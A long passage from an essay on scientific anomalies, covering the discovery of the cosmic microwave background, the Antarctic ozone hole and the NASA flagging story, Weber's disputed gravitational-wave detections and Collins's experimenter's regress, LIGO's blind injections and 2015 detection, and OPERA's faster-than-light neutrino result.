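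They intended their first background measurement, at a wavelength of 7.35 cm, as a control. The halo should have contributed less than 0.1 K at that wavelength, so finding nothing would show that they understood their equipment. The discovery came from a surprise in this control, although Baker's immunologists were less likely to propose new hypotheses about surprises in controls than about other surprises.

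Penzias built a cold load, a reference source consisting of an absorber in liquid helium at 4.2 K. Wilson built a switch that connected the amplifier to either the antenna or the cold load. The amplifier's own noise was the same in both positions, so it cancelled out when the two readings were compared.

They expected the antenna, pointed straight up, to give 3.3 K, 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the antenna's walls and the ground. (Ohm's excess was also 3.3 K, by coincidence.) Instead, it gave as much noise as the cold load with a little noise added, about 7.5 K in total. Any loss they had overlooked in the cold load would mean that the load, and therefore the antenna, was warmer than they thought. The load couldn't be colder than liquid helium, which is at 4.2 K. Even at that temperature, the load and about 2.6 K of added noise would put the antenna at 6.8 K, about twice what they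 expected.

Ohm had been able to spread the excess over five uncertain components, but Penzias and Wilson had to place theirs in the antenna or beyond it. They worked through the possible causes:

- Some astronomers thought the atmosphere contributed about 5 K. Tilting the antenna makes it look through more air, twice as much at 30 degrees above the horizon as straight up, and the rise in noise fitted a contribution of about 2.3 K overhead.
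- Man-made noise should have been strongest towards New York City, but in that direction, as everywhere else on the horizon, they saw little more than the warmth of the Earth.
- Our galaxy should have contributed about 0.02 K away from the Milky Way, and its contribution would have varied across the sky. Individual radio sources had similar spectra, so the same argument ruled them out.
- A source in the solar system would have changed its position over the year, and the noise did not change.
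- A nuclear explosion at high altitude in 1962 had filled the radiation belts around the Earth with charged particles, but their radiation should have faded during the year.
- Radiation from the ground might have leaked in from behind. They put a transmitter in ten places around the antenna, turned the horn through a full circle each time, and concluded that the leak was under 0.1 K.
- The antenna itself might have been at fault. They evicted a pair of pigeons and cleaned up the droppings, put aluminium tape over the riveted joints, and took apart the narrow throat of the horn. None of this made more than a small difference.

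For some time they set the noise aside and concentrated on measurements it didn't affect, because they wanted to finish some of these before disturbing the antenna. But they couldn't measure the halo until they understood the noise, so they had a reason to return to it that Ohm didn't have.

Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, reported an excess of 3.5 K that was the same in all directions, unpolarised, and steady from July 1964 to April 1965. The table compares their budget with Ohm's, adding the uncertainties in both cases.

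| | Ohm | Penzias and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Whole receiving system | Antenna against cold load |
| Measured temperature | 22.2 ± 2.2 K | 6.7 ± 0.3 K |
| Sum of known sources | 18.9 ± 3.0 K | 3.2 ± 0.7 K |
| Excess | 3.3 ± 5.2 K | 3.5 ± 1.0 K |

The excess had hardly changed, but its uncertainty was about a fifth of what it had been.

### What Dicke's group added

Penzias and Wilson trusted their measurement but could not explain it. Penzias happened to mention it to Bernard Burke of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who recalled hearing about theoretical work by James Peebles in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. The group was already building an instrument to look for the radiation Peebles had predicted. Penzias called Dicke, and the Princeton group came to see the equipment. The two groups agreed to publish letters side by side.

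Dicke, Peebles and colleagues argued in *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (1965) that the universe might once have been hotter than ten billion degrees. It would then have contained so many electrons that light could not travel far before being absorbed, and the radiation would have settled into the spectrum of a body at a single temperature. As the universe expanded, the spectrum would have kept this shape while its temperature fell in inverse proportion to the size of the universe. Astronomers now call this radiation the cosmic microwave background.

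This theory explained the features that had made the noise look like a fault in the antenna, since radiation filling the universe should arrive equally from every direction in every season. It also predicted that the background would have the same temperature at other wavelengths, whereas known radio sources were much brighter at long ones. A survey at 74 cm had already ruled out those sources as the cause of the noise. In December 1965 the Princeton group tested this prediction at 3.2 cm and measured 3.0 K, with an uncertainty of half a degree.

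The theory had not predicted the measured temperature, however. According to Wilson, Peebles's draft gave a minimum of 10 K. Dicke's group also favoured a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses, but noted that their argument didn't depend on it. Penzias and Wilson left cosmology out of their own letter, except to cite the Dicke group's letter as a possible explanation, because they thought the measurement might hold up even if the theory proved wrong.

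Other physicists predicted the radiation but missed the signal. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted a temperature of 5 K in 1949. In 1964 the Soviet physicists Doroshkevich and Novikov also calculated the radiation and, according to Europhysics News (1979), decided that the Bell Labs horn would be the ideal instrument for finding it. They cited Ohm's paper, but Wilson reports that they misunderstood it and concluded that the temperature was near zero. The paper is easy to misread. Ohm obtained his figure for the sky, 2.3 K, by tilting the antenna, which can't reveal radiation that is equally strong in every direction. Because the figure agrees with the theoretical value for the atmosphere alone, it seems to leave no room for any other radiation.

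Decades before the 1965 discovery of the background radiation, Andrew McKellar used the absorption of starlight by cyanogen molecules in space to calculate that the molecules were at 2.3 K. After the discovery, three researchers independently realised that the radiation was keeping the molecules at that temperature.

### Low ozone at Halley Bay

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. By the early 1980s, scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigeration and as solvents, to slowly destroy some of it. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists predicted a loss of only about 1% per decade and expected to see it first at a height of about 40 km.

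Scientists measure the total amount of ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). A pure layer of 300 DU of ozone would be 3 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure.

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground since the late 1950s. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that springtime ozone over the Survey's Halley Bay station had fallen sharply. In October 1983 it dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon and colleagues, 1986) put the October values for 1980–84 about 30% below those of earlier springs. Farman and colleagues pointed out that the reassuring predictions came from models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north, which people had often accepted by default as global estimates.

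### Did NASA's software delete the ozone hole?

In the popular version of the story, a NASA satellite had been recording the hole all along, but software threw away the low values as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared. Teachers often use the story as a warning about outliers, according to *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page in the OzDASL collection of statistics examples. Doubts about the story go back to at least 1990, when the mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim published a letter titled *Robustness of statistical gossip and the Antarctic ozone hole*.

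The Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, measured ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space, and software calculated ozone levels from those readings. Small errors in the readings can produce large errors in the calculated ozone, so the software had to start from realistic profiles of how ozone varies with height. Its 21 profiles had ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). It could not reliably interpret readings far outside that range, so it flagged them as suspect. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Schmidt, 2017) gives the cut-off as 180 DU. The flag therefore marked the limits of the calibration and did not require anyone to have decided that such low ozone was impossible.

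The software did not delete the readings. Joseph Farman, who led the British team and harshly criticized how little attention NASA paid to its data, said "at least they didn't delete it" in an interview quoted in the comments on Schmidt's article. Flagging data keeps it available for later study, unlike the filters at particle colliders, which permanently discard most data.

Bhartia and McPeters also deny that NASA had to wait for the British paper. In their account, processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not have the October 1983 data until June 1984 (Schmidt says August). The team noticed the very low values within hours. They first suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. According to Schmidt, readings from the rest of the world looked normal, which made a general sensor fault less likely.

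The team then looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station, which they trusted, had reported about 300 DU, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, but its scientists did not report the mistake in print until 1986. In October 1984 the station sent new readings directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite. The team submitted an abstract to a conference in December 1984 and presented their map of the hole at the conference in August 1985, three months after the British paper came out.

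Some of this account relies on what team members remembered many years later. Farman gave a less flattering version, in which NASA was flagging about 70% of its October data and nobody was looking at it, because nobody had set up the system to report how much it was setting aside. But he also said that NASA knew in about January 1985, before his paper appeared, and Schmidt has published a copy of the abstract. So the popular story is wrong about the deletion and almost certainly wrong about when NASA noticed. It is harder to know how closely anyone examined the data in the summer of 1984.

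Farman identified a real weakness in flagging. A single flagged reading probably means very little, but a sudden jump in the number of flags is itself an anomaly. Schmidt says the NASA team did notice such a jump.

### Why confirmation took so long

NASA's caution over the South Pole readings was reasonable. In the worked example earlier, which used invented figures, a different method confirmed 90% of real effects and 3% of artefacts. If that method fails to confirm a result that had a 50% chance of being real, the chance falls to about 9%. The calculation assumes that the second instrument is working normally, which it wasn't in this case.

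Better communication would have helped. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British team wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, reporting ozone values of around 200 DU and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. A reply in November said the letter had gone to a colleague there, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone told the satellite team, who worked at a different centre. The British data were also missing from the international archive that NASA used to check its satellite measurements.

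The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi recorded very low ozone at Syowa station in 1982 and presented the results at a conference in 1984. Martin Heimann, in a comment on Schmidt's article, says attendees told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration.

Even if the letter had reached the right people, it might not have caused alarm. Satellites had recorded values of about 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970, and nobody had known whether they were errors. The British paper surprised Bhartia and McPeters by showing a decline over the years, which a filter that examines readings one at a time cannot detect.

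### What the later observers had

Penzias and Wilson succeeded where Ohm had failed, mainly because their error budget was smaller. The British had a similar advantage over NASA because they had about 25 years of measurements from the same station and could see how much October ozone normally varied. Nimbus-7 had covered only five Antarctic springs, and contamination had damaged its ozone instruments within a year of launch. An international panel had already judged the instruments unfit for tracking the small losses that the models predicted.

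Independent instruments confirmed both signals, although the South Pole readings show that a second instrument can also delay a discovery. A satellite map then showed that the ozone loss extended over all of Antarctica, which the Halley Bay readings couldn't show.

Theory explained a signal that Penzias and Wilson had already measured well, whereas the accepted models of ozone made its loss harder to believe. Farman and colleagues proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone in the very cold air of the polar spring, but other scientists suggested that changes in air circulation or the solar cycle were responsible. Research flights in 1987 showed that chlorine was the cause, about two years after the satellite had confirmed the loss. So scientists needed an explanation to know what the ozone loss meant, but not to establish that it was real.

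### The results that history forgets

People remember these cases because the signals turned out to be real and important, so the cases are not evidence that scientists should set aside fewer anomalies. Suppose laboratories set aside 1,000 odd results, of which 5 are real, and histories of science record only those 5. The histories would be the same if the laboratories had set aside 100 results or 100,000. Readers can learn from them how a sensible dismissal goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

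This selection by hindsight has the opposite effect from the one that made Polanyi's argument look stronger. Most of the artefacts that people rightly ignored are missing from the record too, so ignoring anomalies looks more foolish than it is.

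## Gravitational waves: deciding whether a detector works

In 1969, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves. According to general relativity, these are ripples in space and time that spread out from violently accelerating masses and very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they cross. Nobody had detected one before, so Weber couldn't test his detector on a known source the way Penzias and Wilson could test their receiver on liquid helium, whose temperature they knew. Other physicists built detectors like Weber's and found nothing. They had to decide whether Weber had mistaken noise for a signal or their own detectors weren't good enough.

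### Weber's bars

Weber hung aluminium cylinders, most weighing about a ton and a half, on steel wires. A gravitational wave would make a cylinder ring at about 1,660 hertz, and crystals attached around its middle would turn the ringing into a voltage. Logan reports in *Gravitational waves*, a progress report from 1973, that heat constantly vibrates the ends of such a bar by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm, and that the events Weber reported had about as much energy as this background. So Weber couldn't tell a wave from a random jolt with only one bar.

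Heat makes separate bars vibrate independently, so Weber used two, one in Maryland and one 1,000 km away at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In 1969 he reported 17 occasions when both bars had jumped within about 0.4 seconds of each other. He looked for links with earthquakes, electric storms, solar flares, power grid surges and network television broadcasts. Logan says that Weber's statistical argument contained a very serious error, but that a correct analysis still left more coincidences than chance would produce.

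Weber made a bolder claim the following year. According to Physical Review Focus' *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, he reported 311 coincidences in seven months, concentrated in the direction of the centre of our galaxy. A fault in the electronics would not obviously produce a pattern aligned with the stars, so people took the claim seriously. But the Earth is transparent to gravitational waves, so coincidences should have peaked twice a day, and Weber's data from an overlapping period had a peak at one of the two times and a dip at the other. The directional pattern later disappeared.

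The energy implied by Weber's claim was also hard to believe. If the source was at the centre of the galaxy, it had to be turning about 1,000 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves every year. Three astrophysicists calculated that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have other visible effects, which astronomers didn't see. This gave the claim a low prior probability but didn't refute it, because the source might have been closer, short-lived, or sending its waves mainly towards us.

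### Counting coincidences at the wrong time

Two noisy detectors will sometimes jump at the same time by chance, so Weber needed to know how often. Weber, Lee and colleagues describe the most developed version of his method in *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments* (1973). Every tenth of a second, each site recorded how sharply the energy of its bar was changing. A computer listed the times when each site's reading crossed a threshold, set to be crossed about 4,000 times a day, and counted the times on both lists. It then shifted one list by a tenth of a second and counted again, and repeated this for many other delays.

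A gravitational wave would travel between the sites in about three thousandths of a second, so if one site's list of events is shifted by several seconds, any coincidences with the other site's list must be accidental. Averaging the number of coincidences over different shifts gives the accidental rate, and any excess over that rate in the unshifted lists is the possible signal.

The method gave about as many chance matches as expected. A day has 864,000 tenths of a second, so two independent lists of 4,000 crossings should match about 4,000 × 4,000 / 864,000 = 18.5 times a day, or 385 times in the 20.8 days of data. Weber's group counted an average of 392 matches with the lists shifted. With no shift, they counted 139 more, an excess of over five standard deviations.

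This method lets physicists measure how often noise produces coincidences without having to understand the noise. But an excess at zero delay shows only that something links the two records. It might be a gravitational wave, a disturbance that reached both sites, or a mistake in the program that compares the lists. The Argonne data travelled by telephone line to the room in Maryland where Weber recorded both signals, and Logan had worried that a disturbance in that room could have affected both. Weber's group responded by recording separately at each site, and the excess remained.

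### Why other physicists stopped believing it

In October 1973, Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* reported null results from IBM, Bell Labs and Moscow. Weber objected that the IBM detector was too small. Its first bar had a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector. He also pointed out that a group in Munich and Frascati, using bars as heavy as his, had found a significant number of coincidences.

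The physicist Richard Garwin of IBM then attacked Weber's own data in a letter that appeared with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974). Garwin first pointed to a programming error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found. If one bar's signal crossed the threshold in the first or last tenth of a second of a block of data, the program wrongly matched it with the next crossing in the other bar. This error had created nearly all of the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass had a copy of.

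A second mistake involved Douglass's own detector. Weber had announced an excess of 2.6 standard deviations between Maryland and Rochester, at a delay he attributed to known differences between the clocks. But one laboratory had recorded in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the records Weber matched were about four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused the excess.

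Garwin also suspected that Weber's group had chosen their thresholds to suit the result, and said Weber had told a conference that when no excess appeared, "we try harder". Garwin's colleague James Levine simulated an extreme version of this. He took two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, tried three thresholds on each stream, and for each segment kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences at zero delay. Although the data contained no signal, this produced an excess of 258 coincidences over a chance level of 1,811, or about six standard deviations.

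A little selection in each segment is enough to do this. A segment had about 45 chance coincidences, with a standard deviation of nearly 7, and choosing the best of nine combinations added only about 6.5. Over 40 segments, though, the added coincidences accumulate while chance fluctuations partly cancel. Raising each segment by one of its standard deviations therefore raises the total by about √40, or roughly six, of the total's standard deviations.

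Levine's separate simulation of Weber's detectors and programs raised a more technical problem. Weber's electronic filter should have spread each pulse over several tenths of a second, but the published excess fell within a single tenth.

Weber replied that he had corrected the programming error within a week, that other laboratories had made bigger mistakes with the same tape, and that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day. He said he had never formally claimed the Rochester result. In *More on gravity waves* (Physics Today, 1975), Garwin answered that none of this addressed his charge that the Maryland group had published no credible evidence.

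The clock mistake seems the most damaging, even though 2.6 standard deviations isn't a large excess. It accidentally tested the analysis on data that could contain no real signal, and Weber's group still reported one. The accusation about thresholds is weaker, since Garwin never showed that Weber had done what Levine simulated. In 1976, Weber's group published results for a wide range of thresholds, with an excess at every one. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, found that nobody in the field tried to answer these results. By 1976, other physicists no longer thought Weber's results worth pursuing.

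Weber's group had also been unusually open about a habit that would have worried Garwin. They reported in 1973 that some tapes, and some apparently reasonable programs, gave no coincidences, and that they traced every such case to extra noise in a detector or in the processing. Like Dunbar's biologists, they blamed the method when a result didn't fit. They were sometimes right, and in one case they demonstrated the extra noise with a test signal. But a group that looks hard for faults only when the waves are missing will tend to discard evidence against the waves.

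### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins was following the dispute as it happened. In 1972, as a graduate student, Collins (2011) drove 5,000 miles around North America in an old Ford to interview scientists, some of whom were building these detectors. Collins came to think that repeating the experiment couldn't settle the matter on its own, and later named the difficulty the experimenter's regress:

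1. To find out whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and see what it records.
2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. If there are strong waves, the right result is to detect them. If there are none, the right result is to detect nothing.
4. Whether there are strong waves is what the physicists were trying to find out.

So a supporter of Weber could treat a null result as proof that the detector was poor, and a critic could treat a positive result the same way. Evidence of the experimenters' skill would help to settle the dispute, but in a new field the only agreed sign of skill may be getting the right answer, and the two sides disagree about what that is.

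*Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) argues that the null results were ambiguous, because each could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Garwin was the first to say publicly and without qualification that Weber was wrong, which seems to have encouraged others to do the same. Weber never accepted that the dispute was over, and he defended his results until he died in 2000.

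### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The regress depends on the idea that competent people can copy an experiment and fail. Collins had evidence for this from a less controversial device, the TEA laser, which is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. In 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how (Collins, 1974, *The TEA Set*).

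Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Even then, the first attempt often failed. Two attempts failed because the builders had learned from someone who had all the details but had never made the laser work. Another group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

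This is good evidence that papers left out something essential, but it is less clear what. Some of it was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and some was information that nobody had recognised as important, such as the inductance of a transformer. Some advice was also misleading. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes to the precise curves that its source seemed to require, while an American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well. Secrecy played a part too. One scientist told Collins, "Let's say I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth ..." and competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything.

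Only the first of these might be impossible to write down. Collins mentions a later article that gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one laboratory still began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the measurements were correct.

Collins acknowledged a crucial difference between the laser and Weber's bars. A working laser can vaporise concrete, so anyone who built one could tell whether they had succeeded. Franklin objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, which he co-wrote, that the laser therefore gives no support to the regress. That seems right if the laser is meant as an example of the regress, but it does support one of the premises, that a failed copy may show only a lack of skill. Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins used the laser to illustrate ordinary science and gravitational waves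 to illustrate science in upheaval, where nobody has such a clear test of success.

### Franklin's strategies

Franklin thinks physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he revised with Slobodan Perovic in 2023, lists strategies that experimenters use to argue that a result is real. It credits two, intervention and independent confirmation, to Hacking.

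| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibrate with a known signal | A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen |
| Reproduce a known artefact | If the sample is in oil, the spectrum of the oil should appear too |
| Use an independent method | Quite different microscopes show the same dense bodies in cells |
| Eliminate alternatives | Before attributing electric discharges to Saturn's rings, scientists ruled out lightning, dust and faults in the data link |
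| Intervene | Staining a cell should change its colour under the microscope |
| Use the pattern in the results | A bad telescope might show Galileo false moons of Jupiter, but not ones that obeyed Kepler's laws |

Experimenters can also appeal to statistics, or to a well-supported theory of the instrument or of the thing studied. Franklin doesn't claim that any combination of these guarantees a correct result.

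Weber's critics checked their results in several ways. They exchanged data and programs. Most of them preferred a linear method of analysis, which was best for short pulses. Weber preferred a nonlinear method and argued that real waves might produce longer pulses, so the critics tried his method on their own data and still found no signal. They also calibrated their detectors.

In *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, Levine and Garwin (1975) describe how thoroughly they tested their detector. Before their bar was ready, they tested their programs on simulated data. They then ran the recorder for days with a signal generator in place of the bar and found about one large false pulse a day. They traced the pulses to a design flaw in the electronics and fixed it. Without that check, they might have mistaken the pulses for gravitational waves. Finally, they gave the bar 100 small electrical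 pushes at random times, each with three times the bar's average thermal energy, and ran their usual analysis without entering the times of the pushes into the program. It detected 98 of them.

Franklin says that Weber, by contrast, couldn't detect such calibration pulses. That looks too strong, because Weber's 1973 paper estimated that the two bars together would detect about 20% of pulses with the average thermal energy. But it put the figure at about 1% for pulses with a sixtieth of that energy. This creates a different problem, because if the seven excess coincidences a day came from pulses that weak, about 700 must have been arriving every day.

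### Can a push stand in for a wave?

Collins answers in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration assumes the test signal resembles the real one. An electrical push on the end of a bar isn't a gravitational wave, so Weber could have refused to accept that a detector good at finding pushes was also good at finding waves. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had.

Weber had once tested his detector using gravity. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes how he and his student Joel Sinsky shook a second bar near the detector, so that its changing gravitational pull made the detector vibrate. Collins argues that Weber could have rejected even this test, because the pull of a nearby object differs from a wave that has travelled across space.

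Franklin concedes that this case was unusual. In most experiments, nobody seriously doubts that the calibration signal resembles the real one. When someone does, physicists work hard to check.

Weber did try one explanation of this kind. He suggested that his bars might store energy that a weak wave could release, making them more sensitive than calculations implied. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested the idea on their own detector. For two months they gave it pushes that were normally too weak to detect, and none ever became detectable. They then gave it stronger pushes in rows of five, all equal. If the first push used up some of the stored energy, the later ones should have had less to release, but the group saw no significant change. Weber could still have said that only a real wave releases the energy. But each such reply adds a special condition to the claim and gives other physicists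 less reason to spend time on it.

Collins establishes that no experiment could have forced Weber to give up, and that there was no formal rule for deciding when he should. Franklin agrees that there is no formal rule by which, for example, four errors discredit a result and three don't. Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. So the two are closer than their dispute suggests. They still disagree about how much the rejection of Weber's result was due to the evidence and how much to Garwin's forcefulness and the interests of the physicists involved.

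Franklin's side of that argument is stronger, mainly because of the programming and clock errors. Physicists could see that two clocks were four hours apart without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. The regress applies when the only test of a detector is whether it finds the disputed signal, and here physicists had other tests. But Collins is probably right about the timing, since a less combative critic than Garwin might have left the question open for longer. According to Inside Science, Douglass recalled that at a conference in June 1974, Garwin offered not to give his talk if Weber or Douglass would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, and Garwin went ahead.

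Later evidence supported the critics. In 1978 the Munich and Frascati group, whose early coincidences Weber had cited, published a final null result from an experiment designed to match his as closely as possible. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that laser detectors eventually became far more sensitive than any bar detector, and they detected no events of the size Weber had claimed.

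### Secret test signals at LIGO

The most important of those laser detectors belong to LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which has one site in Washington state and another about 3,000 km away in Louisiana. The detector at each site sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the distances the light travels. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other.

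After Weber, physicists in this field were very afraid of announcing another false detection. LIGO's teams tuned their searches on data that couldn't contain a coincident signal, and fixed their thresholds before looking at the real coincidences, which dealt with the threshold problem Levine had simulated. But a group that is too cautious may dismiss a real wave, so LIGO tested for this with blind injections. A few people could secretly move the mirrors as a passing wave would, and keep quiet until their colleagues had decided what the signal was.

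Collins followed one of these exercises from the inside, as scientists tried to make sense of the Equinox Event, a candidate from September 2007 that turned out to be an injection. Physics World's *The ghost in the machine*, a review of the resulting book, compares their attempt to a detective novel.

The better-known test came on 16 September 2010, when a strong fake signal appeared at both LIGO sites. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Researchers from LIGO and its European partner Virgo, who didn't know it was fake, spent six months checking it. They calculated that noise would imitate it only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. The leaders told them the truth when they opened the "envelope" at a meeting in California in March 2011.

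In the Big Dog test, unlike in Dunbar's recordings of biologists, somebody knew the right answer and could check the scientists' judgement against it. They passed, but the people running the test had planted only a good imitation of a wave, so it could show whether the collaboration would miss a real signal but not how easily it would mistake an artefact for one. Collins's objection still holds in principle, since moving a mirror isn't the same as sending a wave past it, but it has less force than it had against Weber's critics because by then physicists had detailed predictions of the waves they were looking for.

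### The event of September 2015

On 14 September 2015, just before the upgraded LIGO detectors were due to begin their first official observing run, software flagged a signal within three minutes of its arrival. Many people first thought it must be another injection. The leaders checked and told their colleagues that nobody had made one.

The signal reached the Louisiana detector 6.9 milliseconds before the one in Washington. Light would take 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so the delay was short enough for a wave moving at the speed of light. The signal's frequency rose from 35 to 250 hertz in about a fifth of a second, which matched the prediction for two black holes, of about 36 and 29 solar masses, spiralling together and merging. At its peak, the signal changed the length of each arm by about one part in 10²¹. The thermal vibration in Weber's bars had been more than 100,000 times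 larger relative to their length.

To find out how often noise would do this, the LIGO and Virgo teams used what they call time slides, which are essentially Weber's delays. They had 16 days of data from both sites. They shifted one record against the other in steps of a tenth of a second, which allowed about 14 million different shifts, and searched each shifted pair for coincidences. If T is the length of the data and d is the step, the total amount of artificial background is:

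T × (T/d) = T²/d ≈ 600,000 years

The real event was stronger than anything in that background. The teams had sorted possible signals into three classes and searched each one, which made a false alarm more likely, so they tripled the estimated false alarm rate to correct for this. In their February 2016 announcement paper, they reported a corrected rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The chance of such a false alarm during the 16 days was therefore below 2 in 10 million, equivalent to 5.1 standard deviations. A separate search for any short burst, whether or not it came from black holes, also found the event, with a significance of 4.6 standard deviations in its most relevant class.

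Time slides have two weaknesses. The 600,000 years reuse the same 16 days of data, so a type of fault that didn't occur in those days won't appear. And, as with Weber's telephone line, a disturbance that reaches both sites at once will produce coincidences only at zero delay, so time slides miss them. The teams therefore examined microphones, magnetometers, seismometers and other sensors at both sites. They had already measured how strongly the detectors responded to such disturbances. Nothing the sensors recorded could account for more than 6% of the signal.

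The researchers also considered whether somebody had faked the signal. They concluded that this would have required insiders with expert knowledge of several parts of the system, and they found no trace of tampering. They had no statistical way to estimate how likely it was that a colleague would do this.

### Where judgement remained

At LIGO, many decisions no longer depended on the person looking at the data, as they had in Weber's time. Software chose the candidates, the teams set thresholds in advance, and time slides gave a false-alarm rate that others could recalculate. People still had to decide which stretches of data were too poor to use, which sensors mattered, and how unlikely a chance coincidence had to be before the teams would announce a discovery.

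Even the time slides involved a choice. During the Big Dog exercise, shifting the data lined up the strong signal at one site with ordinary noise at the other, producing extra false coincidences called little dogs. If the signal was real, they didn't belong in an estimate of the noise. But removing them meant assuming the signal was real, which the estimate was supposed to help determine. The collaboration argued at length about this small version of Collins's regress. In 2015 the choice made little difference, because the event was stronger than the background with or without such coincidences.

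A weaker candidate, from 12 October 2015, fell short of the threshold for a detection. Noise would produce a signal like it about once every 2.3 years, so the chance of that happening during the 16 days was about 2%. The teams therefore gave it a name beginning with LVT, for "LIGO-Virgo trigger", instead of GW. In 2018, after improving their analysis, they reclassified it as a gravitational wave.

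Black holes merging in empty space should give off little or no light, so astronomers couldn't expect a telescope to confirm LIGO's 2015 detection. They got an independent check, comparable to testing the laser on concrete, in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger, and within hours telescopes found a new point of light in the part of the sky the detectors had identified.

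## Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in an underground laboratory in Italy, announced that neutrinos had reached them slightly sooner than light would have. Neutrinos are particles with no electric charge and almost no mass, and they pass through rock almost unimpeded. According to special relativity, they can't travel faster than light. Weber's critics had pointed to mistakes in his analysis, but for months nobody could find anything wrong with OPERA's. Many physicists nevertheless thought, correctly, that the result was an artefact.

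### Timing neutrinos over 730 km

OPERA was built mainly to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target, and these neutrinos travelled through the Earth's crust to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain. In 2007 the American experiment MINOS measured a neutrino speed slightly above that of light. The excess was only 1.8 standard deviations, but it prompted OPERA's physicists to attempt a better measurement.

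The OPERA team needed a distance and two times to calculate the neutrinos' speed. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives the distance as 731,278.0 metres, with an uncertainty of 20 cm. Light travels that far in about 2.44 milliseconds, and the 20 cm uncertainty changes that time by less than a nanosecond (a billionth of a second, or ns).

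Ordinary GPS receivers would have left the clocks at the two ends uncertain by about 100 ns, so the team installed a better receiver and an atomic clock at each end. The Swiss and German national measurement institutes checked that the two systems agreed. At Gran Sasso, the time signal travelled from the surface to OPERA's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The team had measured that delay in 2006 as 40,996 ns, give or take 1 ns, and a check with a portable atomic clock in 2007 gave the same result.

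The departure time was harder to measure, because each burst of protons lasted 10,500 ns and nobody could tell which proton had produced a particular neutrino. So the team recorded how the number of protons rose and fell during each burst. They added up these shapes for the bursts that had produced a detected neutrino, then shifted the total in time until it best matched the neutrinos' arrival times. With about 16,000 neutrinos, they could locate the best fit to within 6.9 ns. They did the analysis blind, so they didn't see the result until they had fixed the method.

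The neutrinos had arrived 60.7 ns early, about 18 metres ahead of light. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 ns, and the systematic uncertainty, which covers known sources of error in the distance, clocks and cables, was 7.4 ns. The square root of the sum of their squares is 10.1 ns, so the result was six standard deviations from zero.

### Reasons for disbelief

Physicists had tested relativity for a century, and engineers had relied on it to design both the accelerator that made the neutrinos and the GPS satellites that timed them. Relativity also had direct support from neutrinos detected in 1987, which came from a supernova, an exploding star, about 170,000 light years away. They arrived within hours of the supernova's light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before it.

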